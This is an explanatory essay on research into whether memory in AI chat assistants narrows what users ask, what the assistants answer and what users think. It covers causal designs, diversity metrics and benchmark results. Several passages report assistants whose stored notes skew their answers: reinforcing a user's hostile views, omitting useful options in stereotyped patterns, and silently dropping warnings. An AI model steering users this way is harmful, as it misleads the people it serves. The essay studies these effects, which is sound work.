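# Testing whether memory in AI assistants narrows what people ask and think: randomized holdouts and staggered launches

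## What does it mean for the assistant, and not the user, to cause the narrowing?

AI chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude offer memory, which is any feature that lets an assistant use a person's earlier conversations in a new one. Several research groups have suggested that memory may narrow people, meaning that the range of topics or viewpoints in their use of the assistant, or in their own thinking, shrinks over months. A shrinking range is easy enough to find in a log of prompts, but it is much harder to tell whether memory caused it, because people's interests also settle on their own.

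Suppose a woman starts using an assistant in January. In her first month she asks about a leaking tap, a tax form, the Ottoman Empire, a birthday poem for her father, spreadsheet formulas and running shoes. By December nearly everything she types is about running. She may have taken a job in a running shop in the spring, or tried several hobbies and stuck with this one. Or the assistant may have stored a note in February that she was training for a race, then kept bringing up running in its answers until she mostly asked about it too. Her log would look much the same in each case, and more than one of these explanations could be true.

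### How memory works

*MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a test of how memory affects the variety of an assistant's answers, describes memory in symbols. A writing procedure W turns the history of past exchanges H into a store of notes M, so that M = W(H). When a new question q arrives, a retrieval procedure R picks the stored notes that seem relevant to it, r = R(M, q). The language model then generates its answer from q and r together. The model is the same with or without memory, and only the text it receives differs.

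The assistant saves most memories without being asked. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from the donated ChatGPT histories of 80 people and found that only 4% followed an explicit instruction, such as "remember" or "note that". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar share, 4.64% of 7,051 updates. Most entries in the donated histories stay close to what the person typed, but some go further. One participant wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the person may have been making a playlist for someone else. Many of the entries also contain information that could steer a conversation. About half included psychological information, and nearly three quarters of those recorded a desire, which includes preferences, wishes and goals.

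*Reglos* (2026) describes a memory system for personal assistants that illustrates the later steps. The system ranks stored items using several kinds of search and packs the top 45 into a block of up to 8,100 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. The block opens with instructions to the model, including "prefer the response grounded in a specific remembered detail about this user". Other instructions rule out preferences that no longer hold or that belong to the user's friends. ChatGPT appears to use memory more sparingly. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, it looks for context in a user's history only when that is likely to improve the answer.

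ChatGPT has had two forms of memory. Saved memories, which OpenAI began testing in February 2024, are a list of notes about the user. Chat-history memory, added in April 2025, draws on past chats beyond that list. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's post about the 2026 redesign of the feature, describes saved memories as notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation in response to strong cues, and chat-history memory as the product of a background process that reviews many conversations. Users can read, edit or delete a saved memory, but material from chat history changes as the system updates it, and the summary that users see may be incomplete. The newest version keeps one continually updated summary and treats the old list as "legacy", although some users can switch back. "With memory" has therefore meant different things depending on the month and the settings.

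### The feedback loop

Memory could change what a person asks only by influencing the person. Stored interests shape the assistant's answers, those answers shape the person's next prompts, and the assistant stores notes from those prompts. Tan and colleagues give the example of a user who has vented about immigration and later asks for local news. The assistant, drawing on its memory of that frustration, may keep suggesting negative stories about people from abroad, which could harden the user's view of foreigners and crowd out other news.

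OpenAI gives a milder example, intended to show memory working well. A user with a few free days in Singapore asks for a plan. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the waterfront, Chinatown, Little India and a day of gardens or beach. When it remembers that the user likes wildlife photography, it gives a full day to a bird park, a river wildlife park and a night safari, and advises against a packed tour of the standard sights. Someone who follows that plan may well ask more about photographing birds at dusk and less about temples afterwards, and those questions can then enter the assistant's memory.

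The step from answers to new prompts has the least evidence behind it. Tan and colleagues used fixed histories, so nobody in their tests read an answer and then typed something new. They list this as a limitation. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) quotes a warning from the researchers Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths about a feedback loop that leaves users ever more confident in their misconceptions. The article also reports that no study had directly tested how personalization affects the presentation of news.

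Dash and colleagues suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones. They compared the wording of stored memories with the user's messages in the same conversation and found an average overlap of 63%. The overlap rose to 70% when they added earlier memories from that conversation to the comparison, and to 84% when they also added memories from the person's past conversations. The last increase may reflect the influence they suggest, but a longer text also gives each word more chances to match.

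Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that picks films or posts to show people, have already had to separate the user's part in a feedback loop from the system's. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user's interest in an item as a number that can change each time the system shows the item. In the paper's simulation, the number usually rises after a click and falls after the user passes the item over. Under fairly mild conditions, interest in an item that keeps reappearing drifts without limit, even if recommendations are random, though the drift is then slow. Four less random algorithms, each showing five items at a time, quickly narrowed both their selections and the user's top interests to the five items with the strongest reinforcement. In this model, the drift comes from how the user responds to exposure,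 and the system determines how fast it happens. The model assumes that response, so it is no evidence that real interests behave this way. The loop also ought to be weaker in chat, where the user can type anything, than in a recommender, which chooses the next item itself.

Data on real users suggest that much narrowing happens without a system causing it. Nguyen (2014) found that the films people rated on the site MovieLens became more alike over time, but less so for users who regularly took the site's recommendations than for those who ignored them. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, later simulated the same pattern, in which people drift towards similar items without a recommender and drift less with one. Because the MovieLens users chose whether to follow recommendations, the comparison cannot show that recommendations kept anyone's taste broad.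 Still, these findings make it risky to blame the system for every decline in variety between January and December, and memory might even broaden what people ask.

### One user, two possible years

The causal question compares two versions of the same person's year. Let Y be the breadth of her use in December, here simply the number of subjects she asks about, though better measures exist. Y(1) is the value Y would take if she had memory from January onwards, and Y(0) the value if she did not. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes, and the effect of memory on her is Y(1) − Y(0). If she began the year with B subjects, her decline with memory on splits in two:

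B − Y(1) = [B − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − Y(1)]

The narrowing that would have happened without memory is B − Y(0). Calling it "user-driven" is loose, because it also includes the effects of her employer, the season and any influence of the assistant that does not depend on memory. System-driven narrowing is Y(0) − Y(1), the part that would not have happened without memory. It is negative if memory broadens her use.

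Suppose four people all start with 12 subjects (the numbers are invented).

| User | Y(0), without memory | Y(1), with memory | Effect of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Ben | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Chloe | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Dev | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| Average | 9 | 7 | −2 |

With memory on, Ana and Chloe both go from asking about 12 subjects to asking about 4, and their logs look alike. Without memory, Ana would still have dropped to 5 because of her new job, while Chloe would have dropped only to 10. Memory therefore caused a loss of one subject for Ana and six for Chloe.

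Each person lives through only one of the two years, so at least one number in every row of the table is always missing. In *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, Athey and Imbens (2016) call this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", a name the statistician Paul Holland gave it. Switching off the assistant's memory for Chloe the following January would not supply her missing number, because by then she would already have been running for a year.

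Random assignment avoids the problem for averages. Suppose researchers pick two of the four people at random to have memory, withhold it from the other two, and subtract the average without memory from the average with it. The six possible draws give differences of −6.5, −4.5, −2, −2, +0.5 and +2.5, whose mean is −2, the average effect in the table. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the general result, that a completely randomized experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect, to Jerzy Neyman's work of 1923. It holds because people who would have narrowed anyway, perhaps because of a new job or hobby, are equally likely to land in either group. If the four had chosen for themselves, and the two with the narrowest interests even without memory (Ana and Ben) had kept it on, the difference would have been −4.5, more than twice the true effect.

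With only four people, a single draw can miss the average effect badly, and two of the six possible draws get its sign wrong, so such a trial needs many users. Even a huge trial would estimate only the average effect. Athey and Imbens state that no randomized experiment can establish what an intervention did to one particular unit, so the woman who turned to running could not learn from a trial whether memory caused the change.

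To define Y(1), we also have to specify which kind of memory the person has, saved notes alone or chat history as well, and for how long. Writing one Y(1) per person assumes that her outcome does not depend on whether other people have memory, which may be false.

### Early guesses and welcome narrowing

The difference between the two kinds of narrowing matters most while the assistant or the user is still uncertain about the user's aims. *HabitusMem* (2026) notes that preferences form through repeated choices and change over time. Some choices also reveal little, as when someone buys a gift to suit a friend's taste. The paper therefore treats memory as a set of beliefs about the user that each new interaction should revise. That works if the interactions are fresh evidence, but inside the loop they are partly a product of the assistant's own answers. If a note about running tilts the answers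 towards running and the user follows them, her next prompts will seem to confirm the note. The record will not show that she might have found a different hobby if an answer had mentioned it.

Users sometimes notice when an assistant guesses wrong about them. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of how AI companions should use memory, one participant said an AI treated them as "introverted" in every situation, although they were sometimes outgoing. Another, who had often confided in the AI, rejected its inference that they wanted a listener and not guidance. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) describes an error that is harder to notice, in which the assistant applies a request to "keep it brief" to later questions the user did not mean it to cover, perhaps about health or money. If the shorter answer leaves out a warning, the user has no way to know.

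Users can correct some of this. The participant with the "introverted" label said that explicit corrections could help, and ChatGPT lets people amend its summary of them. OpenAI also says that its newer system revises notes as time passes, so that a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore later describes it as a past trip. An interest in running, unlike a trip, has no date after which the note is plainly out of date.

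Narrowing caused by memory isn't necessarily harmful. In another of OpenAI's examples, an underwater photographer asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure. Without memory, ChatGPT lists triggers, cables and housings for several brands. With a record of the photographer's equipment, it recommends a trigger that fits. The second answer is much narrower, but the photographer would almost certainly prefer it.

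Researchers who measure narrowing allow for this. Tan and colleagues avoided test questions that call for an answer in line with the user's preferences, because concentrated answers to those questions may simply be appropriate personalization. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for missing options that would have been useful to the particular user, and accept that whether the behavioural effects of personalization are desirable depends on what the assistant is for.

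The same goes for a year of use. If the woman wanted to finish a marathon, an assistant that kept her on the subject may have helped her, even if the system caused most of her narrowing. Someone else may narrow entirely on their own, with memory off, and regret it. Researchers who want to call an effect harmful would have to ask people what they wanted, preferably in January, before a year of use could influence their answers.

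## How can narrowing be measured without mistaking something else for it?

Counting the subjects in the woman's December log roughly measures the range of what she chooses to ask about, which is one of three things that memory might narrow. Another is the range of the assistant's answers, for example whether it keeps suggesting the same few books when she asks what to read. The third is the range of views she holds away from the assistant, when she argues with a colleague or decides how to vote. The log contains her prompts and the assistant's answers, but researchers have to ask her to learn about her views.

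### Answers, prompts and views

The assistant's answers are the easiest to study because this needs no participants. Tan and colleagues asked a model each question ten times and measured how many substantively different answers it gave. If memory lowers that number, the assistant is offering less variety. That doesn't by itself show that the user's thinking has narrowed, because the user may ignore the suggestions, ask for others or get ideas from other sources.

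A system can change what it shows people without making their choices less varied. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) asked 348 people to pick at least ten titles from catalogues of 150 films, books or podcasts. The titles appeared in random order, in an order chosen by ChatGPT, or in one chosen by a personalized version of ChatGPT. The variety of people's choices did not differ significantly between the three groups. The study covered a single session, and everyone could scroll through all 150 titles. An assistant usually mentions only a few, so a year of chat could have more influence. Still, knowing the order in which people saw the titles would not have been enough to infer what they chose.

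An assistant's manner seems to affect what people type. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 9,586 new users of the platform Agnes AI either a warm, engaging persona or a concise, neutral one, with the same model behind both. Over 18 days, users with the warm persona divided their messages more evenly between getting tasks done, socializing and seeking knowledge. The experiment varied persona rather than memory, but it provides a little of the missing evidence that an assistant's answers can change a person's next prompts.

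People's prompts are a poor guide to their views, and even to their interests. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that participants' topics became steadily more diverse over time, with a marked rise after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and suggests that this may reflect growing reliance and trust. Someone who used to ask only about programming, and now also asks about cooking and her health, may have cared about all three from the start but previously asked her sister about the other two. A fall in the range of topics is just as ambiguous, since she may have taken her tax questions to an accountant or another chatbot.

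The direction of the trend also varies between datasets. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and counted the different purposes and subject areas in each person's conversations. Both counts fell by roughly 10–30% between the first and last quarters of a user's active days. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, the less active users explored more over time.

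### Three measures of topic range

Topic entropy measures, in bits, how evenly a person spreads prompts over topics. If pᵢ is the share of prompts on topic i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With eight equally frequent topics, every share is 1/8 and H is 3 bits. With four topics whose shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8,

H = (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits

Raising 2 to the power H gives the equivalent number of equally common topics, which is 8 in the first case and about 3.4 in the second. Someone who asks only about running has an H of 0.

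At least, she does if "running" counts as a single topic. If the list has separate entries for running shoes, training plans and sore knees, she could score almost 1.6 bits while asking only about running. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) object that entropy can count closely related concepts as entirely different ones. Very broad categories can instead hide narrowing. A woman who stops asking about the Ottoman Empire and asks about marathons instead is still seeking knowledge, so the three purposes that Li and colleagues used might show no change.

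Researchers often divide entropy by its maximum so that scores run from 0 to 1. The maximum has to come from a fixed list of topics. If it comes from the number of topics a person used each month, someone who spreads their questions equally across eight topics one month and two the next scores 1 both times.

Average embedding similarity can measure narrowing without a list of topics. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The researcher averages the cosine over every pair of a person's prompts, and a higher average means a narrower range. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalization, uses the same average to score how repetitive an assistant's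 memory-based answers are.

The average similarity between a person's prompts can hide how many subjects she asks about. Suppose that two prompts on the same subject have a similarity of 0.8. One person divides her prompts equally between two unrelated subjects, such as tax law and birdwatching, with a similarity of 0.1 between them. Her average is about 0.45. Another person divides her prompts equally among ten related subjects, with similarities of 0.5 between them, and averages about 0.53. By this measure, the person with two subjects has the broader range. Whether that is right depends on what the researcher means by narrow.

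Embeddings also respond to wording. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI writing tool that Change.org launched in three countries eleven weeks before launching it in Australia. Access to the tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 0.056, from a baseline of 0.240. It also made the median petition 49% longer, and verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became more common in titles. Part of the increase in similarity may therefore come from a shared AI style rather than from petitioners campaigning for a narrower range of causes.

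Qiu and colleagues designed a third measure, lineage diversity, to take account of how closely concepts are related. They had a language model extract short concepts such as "climate change" from the conversations in WildChat, then used embeddings to sort more than five million of them into a tree. Specific concepts sit at the bottom, broader clusters sit above them, and the root contains everything. For a person's collection of concepts C and a tree T, the score is

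D = (log |T| − log E[ |T| / |T_l(u,v)| ]) / log |T|

Here u and v are two concepts drawn at random from C, and l(u,v) is the smallest cluster that contains both. |T_l(u,v)| is the number of concepts in that cluster, |T| is the number in the whole tree, and E is the average over all draws. The score is 1 if the smallest cluster containing each pair is the whole tree, and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

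Suppose a tree has 10,000 concepts and each subject is a cluster of 100, with different subjects meeting only at the root. For someone who stays within one subject, the ratio inside the brackets is 100 for every pair, except in the rare case where the same concept is drawn twice. Using base-10 logarithms, the score is then (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. For someone who divides their time equally between two subjects, the ratio is 100 for half the pairs and 1 for the rest, which averages 50.5 and gives a score of 0.57. Eight equal subjects give 0.72. The topic entropies of these three people would be 0, 1 and 3 bits.

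Splitting "running" into shoes, plans and knees would hardly raise the lineage score, because those concepts would still meet inside the running cluster. But closely related pairs have by far the largest ratios and dominate the average, so one intense hobby can pull down the score of a person who also asks about many other things. The size of a cluster also depends on what people in the dataset discuss. If many of them are programmers, the programming cluster will be large, so two programming concepts may look further apart than two gardening concepts.

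### From topics to viewpoints

Qiu and colleagues mostly restricted their analysis to the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. But a supporter and an opponent of gun control would both contribute the concept "gun control", so lineage diversity measures which contested subjects people raise, not which positions they take. Someone might ask about immigration every day and weigh many positions on it, while someone else asks about fifty subjects and brings the same outlook to all of them.

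A researcher coding viewpoints has to hold the issue fixed. In a separate simulation with artificial agents, Qiu and colleagues had one language model find the main line of disagreement on an issue and pick an extreme statement at each end. A second model then placed every agent's statement on a scale from 0 to 1 between those extremes. This works well for tracking a population, but for one person it gives only a position, not the range of views they consider. Someone at 0.9 may still take the opposing case seriously.

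To measure a person's range of views, researchers can describe five positions on an issue and ask her to divide 100 points among them according to their merit. The entropy formula applies to these points as it does to topics. Researchers can also ask her for reasons on every side and have raters count the distinct ones. The issue should be one on which informed people disagree. When someone stops thinking that a false rumour might be true, her range of views shrinks, but that narrowing isn't harmful.

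Prompts are a weak substitute for asking users what they think. People request arguments they reject, perhaps to prepare for a debate, and a user whose assistant has already noted her politics has less reason to mention them again.

### How memory distorts the log

That last problem is more general. Without memory, a user might type, "I'm vegetarian, I have a bad knee and I'm running a marathon in May. What should I eat tonight?" With memory, she can type just the question. Software that extracts concepts would find vegetarianism, knee pain, marathons and food in the first version and only food in the second, although she wants to know the same thing.

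The bias can also run in the opposite direction. If the assistant has no memory and she mentions the marathon whenever she asks about food, sleep or work, the repetition makes her prompts look alike. Switching memory on would remove the repetition and make her prompts seem more varied. Researchers can reduce the problem by separating the request from the background in both groups and labelling only the request. The labeller, human or machine, should not see the stored notes or the assistant's reply, because those could lead it to treat the marathon as part of the prompt in the memory group alone.

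Measured entropy also depends on how many prompts are sampled. If a person is equally interested in eight topics, her true entropy is 3 bits, but a researcher who samples ten of her prompts will calculate only 2.4 bits on average, because small samples miss some topics and over-represent others. With 30 prompts the average is 2.8, and with 90 it is 2.9. Real studies span this range. Users in the Agnes AI experiment averaged about eleven exchanges each, while participants in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) made about 90 queries each in roughly two weeks. If memory spares people some follow-up questions, they will leave fewer prompts and look narrower for that reason alone.

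When Qiu and colleagues modelled the diversity of heavy users' conversations, the number of samples strongly predicted topic entropy (p < 0.001) but not lineage diversity (p = 0.58). This favours lineage diversity, their measure, though a missing correlation in one dataset doesn't prove that the number of samples has no effect on it.

In the Agnes AI study, the warm persona raised the entropy of users' purposes by 5.8%, but it also raised the number of exchanges by 24.2%, and Li and colleagues' main statistical model did not adjust for that number. Larger samples may account for some of the extra variety, but probably not all of it. In first sessions, exchanges rose by about 16% both among people who had opened with small talk or personal matters and among people who had opened with a request for knowledge, yet entropy rose significantly only in the first group. Sample size may also have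 affected the Bing Copilot decline, because Hicke and Tomlinson compared quarters with equal numbers of active days but not necessarily equal numbers of conversations.

The usual remedy is to draw the same number of prompts at random from every person in every month, say 30, calculate the entropy, and average over many draws. Taking at most one prompt from each conversation keeps a single long exchange from dominating the sample. However, anyone with fewer than 30 usable prompts drops out. If memory encourages people to use the assistant more, fewer will drop out of the memory group, and the two groups will no longer be comparable. A lower threshold loses fewer people but gives noisier estimates. Reporting the unadjusted figures is also useful, because a person who asks more questions on more subjects because of memory really has broadened her use.

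Researchers cannot read a million prompts, so they have a language model assign the topics. Hicke and Tomlinson adapted instructions from an earlier study in which GPT-4's labels matched people's moderately well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57 for the user's purpose and 0.70 for the subject area. A label can also measure something other than what was intended. When Hicke and Tomlinson had a model judge whether users had completed their tasks, it often marked a conversation "incomplete" because the user had no particular task and had typed only "Hi."

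If the labeling model made the same errors with and without memory, they would mostly make a real difference between the groups harder to detect. But short prompts are harder to label, and memory probably makes prompts shorter. Suppose both groups divide their prompts evenly among the same eight topics, but the model cannot classify a fifth of the memory group's prompts. If it labels those prompts "other", the group's measured entropy rises from 3 bits to 3.12. If it labels them all "cooking", entropy falls to 2.85. Both changes come from mislabeling alone. Researchers can check for this by having people label a random sample of prompts from each group, without knowing which group each prompt came from, and then comparing the model's error rates in the two groups.

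### The memory-free probe

Researchers can avoid many of these problems with a memory-free probe. Everyone does the same standard task with memory off, including people who have had it on all year, so stored notes cannot affect the results. If memory was assigned at random during the year, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the people themselves.

To measure the range of topics, researchers could ask participants to "write down twelve questions you would like to ask an assistant this week, on any subject." Participants write all twelve before seeing any answers, so the answers cannot influence the later questions. Raters sort the questions into a fixed list of subject areas, perhaps the thirty that Hicke and Tomlinson used, and calculate the entropy. Everyone writes twelve questions, so the counts are equal. The film, book and podcast catalogues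 of Matz and colleagues, shown in random order, would also work as a test of taste.

A viewpoint task can be done without the assistant. Participants might read a neutral description of a plan to close a town's main street to cars, then list every consideration that a reasonable resident could raise. They would then divide 100 points among options such as closing the street, closing it only at weekends and leaving it open. Raters would count the distinct considerations on each side. Memory is unlikely to affect opinions on a subject that a participant never discusses with the assistant, so it would make sense to add an issue that she said in January she cared about.

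Probes also have weaknesses. People who know researchers will read their questions may try to sound curious. People used to an assistant with memory may write tersely out of habit, so raters still have to separate requests from background. A monthly exercise in thinking of varied questions might also broaden what everyone asks and thinks, which would keep the comparison fair but could shrink the effect.

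A probe will also miss narrowing that occurs only while memory is on. The woman may still list twelve unrelated questions in the probe, yet return to running whenever the assistant mentions it. If her logged questions narrowed while her probe answers stayed varied, that would suggest that memory had changed how she used the assistant but not her wider interests. A good study would therefore collect both logs and probe answers.

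### Narrower users who differ more from one another

All the measures so far describe one person at a time. Memory might narrow what each user asks about and still make users more different from one another. In the invented example below, four people would each divide their prompts equally among four topics if the assistant had no memory, but with memory each concentrates on a different topic.

| Share of prompts (%) | Running | Cooking | History | Money | Entropy (bits) |
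|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each user, without memory | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 2.00 |
| Eva, with memory | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.36 |
| Finn, with memory | 10 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 1.36 |
| Gita, with memory | 10 | 10 | 70 | 10 | 1.36 |
| Hugo, with memory | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 1.36 |
| All four pooled, with memory | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 2.00 |

Each user's entropy falls by about a third, and the overlap between any two users (the share of their prompts in the same topics) drops from 100% to 40%. A researcher who pooled all the prompts before calculating entropy would get 2 bits both times and conclude that nothing had changed.

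Matz and colleagues found something close to this pattern when AI agents chose on people's behalf. In the experiment with films, books and podcasts, agents given a summary of a participant's ChatGPT history picked less popular titles than the participant did, which made the selections more distinctive. Agents without any personal information picked far more popular titles. The personalized agents' selections were narrower than the participants' own when measured by the average embedding distance between titles, but about as varied when measured by topic entropy. A study using only topic entropy would have missed the narrowing. In an earlier test with the Facebook pages of 1,000 users, personalized agents did reduce topic entropy, and their choices were slightly less distinctive than a random selection from the pages each user followed. The agents made the choices in both studies, so the results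 concern what a system selects for a person, not what the person comes to like.

Pooled data can also change when individuals hardly do. Between April and September 2024, the share of simple factual queries in Hicke and Tomlinson's sample of all Bing Copilot conversations fell from 62.4% to 49.2%, while research and writing requests became more common. Individual users' habits barely changed over the same months, and most of the shift came from newcomers who used the assistant differently from the start. To measure narrowing, researchers therefore have to calculate each person's range and follow the same people over time before averaging.

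## Does memory narrow the answers an assistant gives?

Researchers can test the first step of the feedback loop, from stored notes to the assistant's answers, without following users for a year. They ask the same model the same question many times, sometimes with notes about a user and sometimes without. Because the researchers decide which answers get the notes, a change in the user's life, such as a new job or hobby, can't explain a difference. In most of these tests, notes narrow the answers, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the question and on how the model receives the notes.

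### Ten answers to one question

Tan and colleagues' benchmark, MemBubble, measures variety most directly. Each of its 1,000 cases starts from a real conversation, taken from WildChat or a similar public collection, in which someone expressed a lasting preference. A language model identified the preference's category, then wrote a question about that category in a different situation. For example, if a person liked to write small cloud programs in Python, the question might be which programming language to use for some other job. The question never mentioned the preference, but the preferred option had to be one reasonable answer among several.

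In one case, a French speaker had praised the jazz guitarist Pat Metheny. Tan and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, to "Name one musician to represent a country at a cultural diplomatic event." In ten tries without memory, it named Yo-Yo Ma seven times, and Fela Kuti, A.R. Rahman and Burna Boy once each. With each of four memory systems it named Metheny all ten times, and with a fifth it named him nine times. A few of the answers had him representing France, although he is American.

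To score variety, another model sorted each set of ten answers into classes. Two answers belong to the same class if someone who has seen one would gain little from the other. Class entropy is the formula for topic entropy applied to these classes, so the answers without memory score

H = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.36 bits

and ten Methenys score 0. Ten entirely different answers would score 3.3 bits. When two people sorted 100 of these sets by hand, their groupings matched the model's almost as well as they matched each other's.

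Tan and colleagues ran all 1,000 questions on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai. They compared five memory systems with two reference conditions, one in which the model saw only the question and one in which it also saw the user's entire history.

| What the model received with the question | Mean class entropy (bits) | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.19 | – |
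| The whole history | 1.19 | +2.4% |
| Notes from MemoryOS | 0.92 | −21.8% |
| Relevant past conversations, unedited | 0.90 | −22.8% |
| Notes from MemoryBank | 0.71 | −39.6% |
| Notes from A-Mem | 0.70 | −39.9% |
| Notes from mem0 | 0.61 | −46.7% |

Across the five memory systems, entropy fell by 34.1% on average. The share of questions to which a model gave essentially the same answer all ten times rose from about 6% without memory to about 34% with it.

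Supplying the whole history barely changed average entropy, even though it contained the same preference. In the Metheny case, GPT-5.6-Luna was given the entire conversation about him and never named him, probably because his name appeared among dozens of unrelated conversations. A memory system instead picks out the relevant passage and places it beside the question. Retrieving that passage unedited cut entropy by almost a quarter, and three of the four systems that first process the history into notes cut it by more.

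The average for the whole history combines very different results, however. Entropy fell by about a quarter for Claude Haiku 4.5 and rose by 13–19% for three other models.

### Is the fall an artefact of the questions?

Tan and colleagues kept a question only if its answers varied without memory. They asked GPT-5.6-Luna each candidate question five times and required a class entropy above 1.4 bits, which rules out any question where the same answer comes up more than twice. A question that always gets the same answer has no variety to lose, so leaving such questions out makes the average drop in variety larger than it would be across everything people ask.

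Some questions may also have passed the filter by luck. If the sorting model grouped answers by musician, Yo-Yo Ma came up at most twice in the five test answers, but he came up seven times in the next ten. If the researchers had compared the five test answers with later answers given with memory, entropy would have seemed to fall even if memory had no effect. They avoided this by drawing ten new answers for every condition, including the one without memory.

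The whole-history condition used the same questions, so entropy had the same room to fall, but average entropy did not drop. The filter therefore cannot have produced the gap between the memory systems and the two reference conditions. Because of the filter, though, the 34% applies only to questions with many good answers, one of which happens to match a stored preference. Nobody knows what share of ordinary prompts fit that description.

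The histories are also artificial composites. Tan and colleagues mixed each person's conversation with up to 50 others drawn at random from strangers, so each "user" has one known preference and a jumble of other interests. In a test on 200 of the cases, the four systems that make notes cut the number of different answers by 1.2 to 1.4, from roughly 3.5, when no other conversations were mixed in, but by only 0.4 to 0.9 when 100 were. For a real user with varied interests, the loss of variety might therefore be smaller than the headline figure. But a real user also returns to the same interests, which could strengthen the effect, and conversations from random strangers don't reproduce that.

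Each question in MemBubble also asks for a single item. An assistant that suggests five musicians might put Metheny first and still mention Yo-Yo Ma. A person also usually asks a question once, not ten times. Someone who asks for a musician, a film and a holiday destination will get three different suggestions even if the assistant would repeat each one on every attempt. MemBubble measures how predictable each answer becomes, but it doesn't measure how much variety one person sees over a month.

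Users can't easily undo the effect by asking for variety. Adding an instruction to give each user a novel answer barely changed the results for GPT-5.6-Luna. Rewording a question ten ways produced more variety in every condition, but all five memory systems still scored below both reference conditions.

### Leaving out useful options

Narrower answers might be better if they leave out only options that are of no use to the person asking. Wang and colleagues designed a test that allows for this. They combined 50 varied user profiles with 100 open-ended requests for advice, which made 5,000 pairs, and pooled the answers to each request into a list of about 20 options. For every pair, a language model marked the options that would be useful to that person. Useful-item recall is the share of those marked options that an answer includes. When the user is a vegetarian, an assistant's score falls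 if it omits a good vegetarian restaurant but not if it omits a steakhouse.

The team tested 13 models with no personal information, with a profile, with extracts from past conversations, and with both the profile and the extracts. The profile listed ten attributes, including age, profession, health, economic status and preferences. Average recall was 81% with no personal information, 55% with extracts, 43% with a profile and 40% with both. The extracts affected some models far more than others. GPT-5.4-mini's recall fell only from 86.5% to 85.1% with extracts, but it fell to 46.9% with a profile.

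Wang and colleagues report that the chance of a model omitting a useful option varied with user attributes such as gender, age and physical health, in a pattern that followed social stereotypes. Telling models to consider first whether the personal information was needed largely stopped them from mentioning irrelevant personal details, but it hardly restored the missing options. GPT-5.4-mini's recall with both kinds of information rose from 39% to 45%, still far below 86.5%.

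The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. In a regression on 800 scored answers, Wang and colleagues estimate that a profile lowered recall by 0.055 and extracts lowered it by 0.025. If recall there runs from 0 to 1, those are drops of 5.5 and 2.5 percentage points, whereas the averages above imply drops of 38 and 26. The verdicts on usefulness also come from a language model rather than from people who had asked for the advice, though human annotators agreed with about 84% of them.

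Both the averages and the regression suggest that a profile narrows answers more than extracts from past conversations do. This matters for predicting the effect of real products because the summary in ChatGPT's newest memory is more like a profile than a set of extracts. However, Wang and colleagues gave the model the profile every time, but gave it extracts only for questions that a separate step flagged as needing them. Part of the difference may therefore come from how often the model received each kind of information.

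### Related notes and a houseplant

Models may narrow their answers because they have trouble ignoring a note that is on topic but does not apply. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. The researchers showed four models a question and one stored preference, and asked whether the preference should be ignored, should support the answer or should determine it. When the right choice was to ignore it, people chose correctly 86% of the time and the models between 6% and 38%. With three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, people ignored all of them in 75% of cases, while GPT-5 never did. The models in this test are now at least a year old, but MemBubble includes several released in 2026 and still finds a large effect.

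Notes on unrelated subjects seem to be much less of a problem. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested six recent OpenAI and Anthropic models on five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, with search results fixed in advance. Each question came with the same ten articles: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. The model received either no memory or a memory of one or two sentences. Each model answered each question ten times under each of ten conditions, for a total of 3,000 trials.

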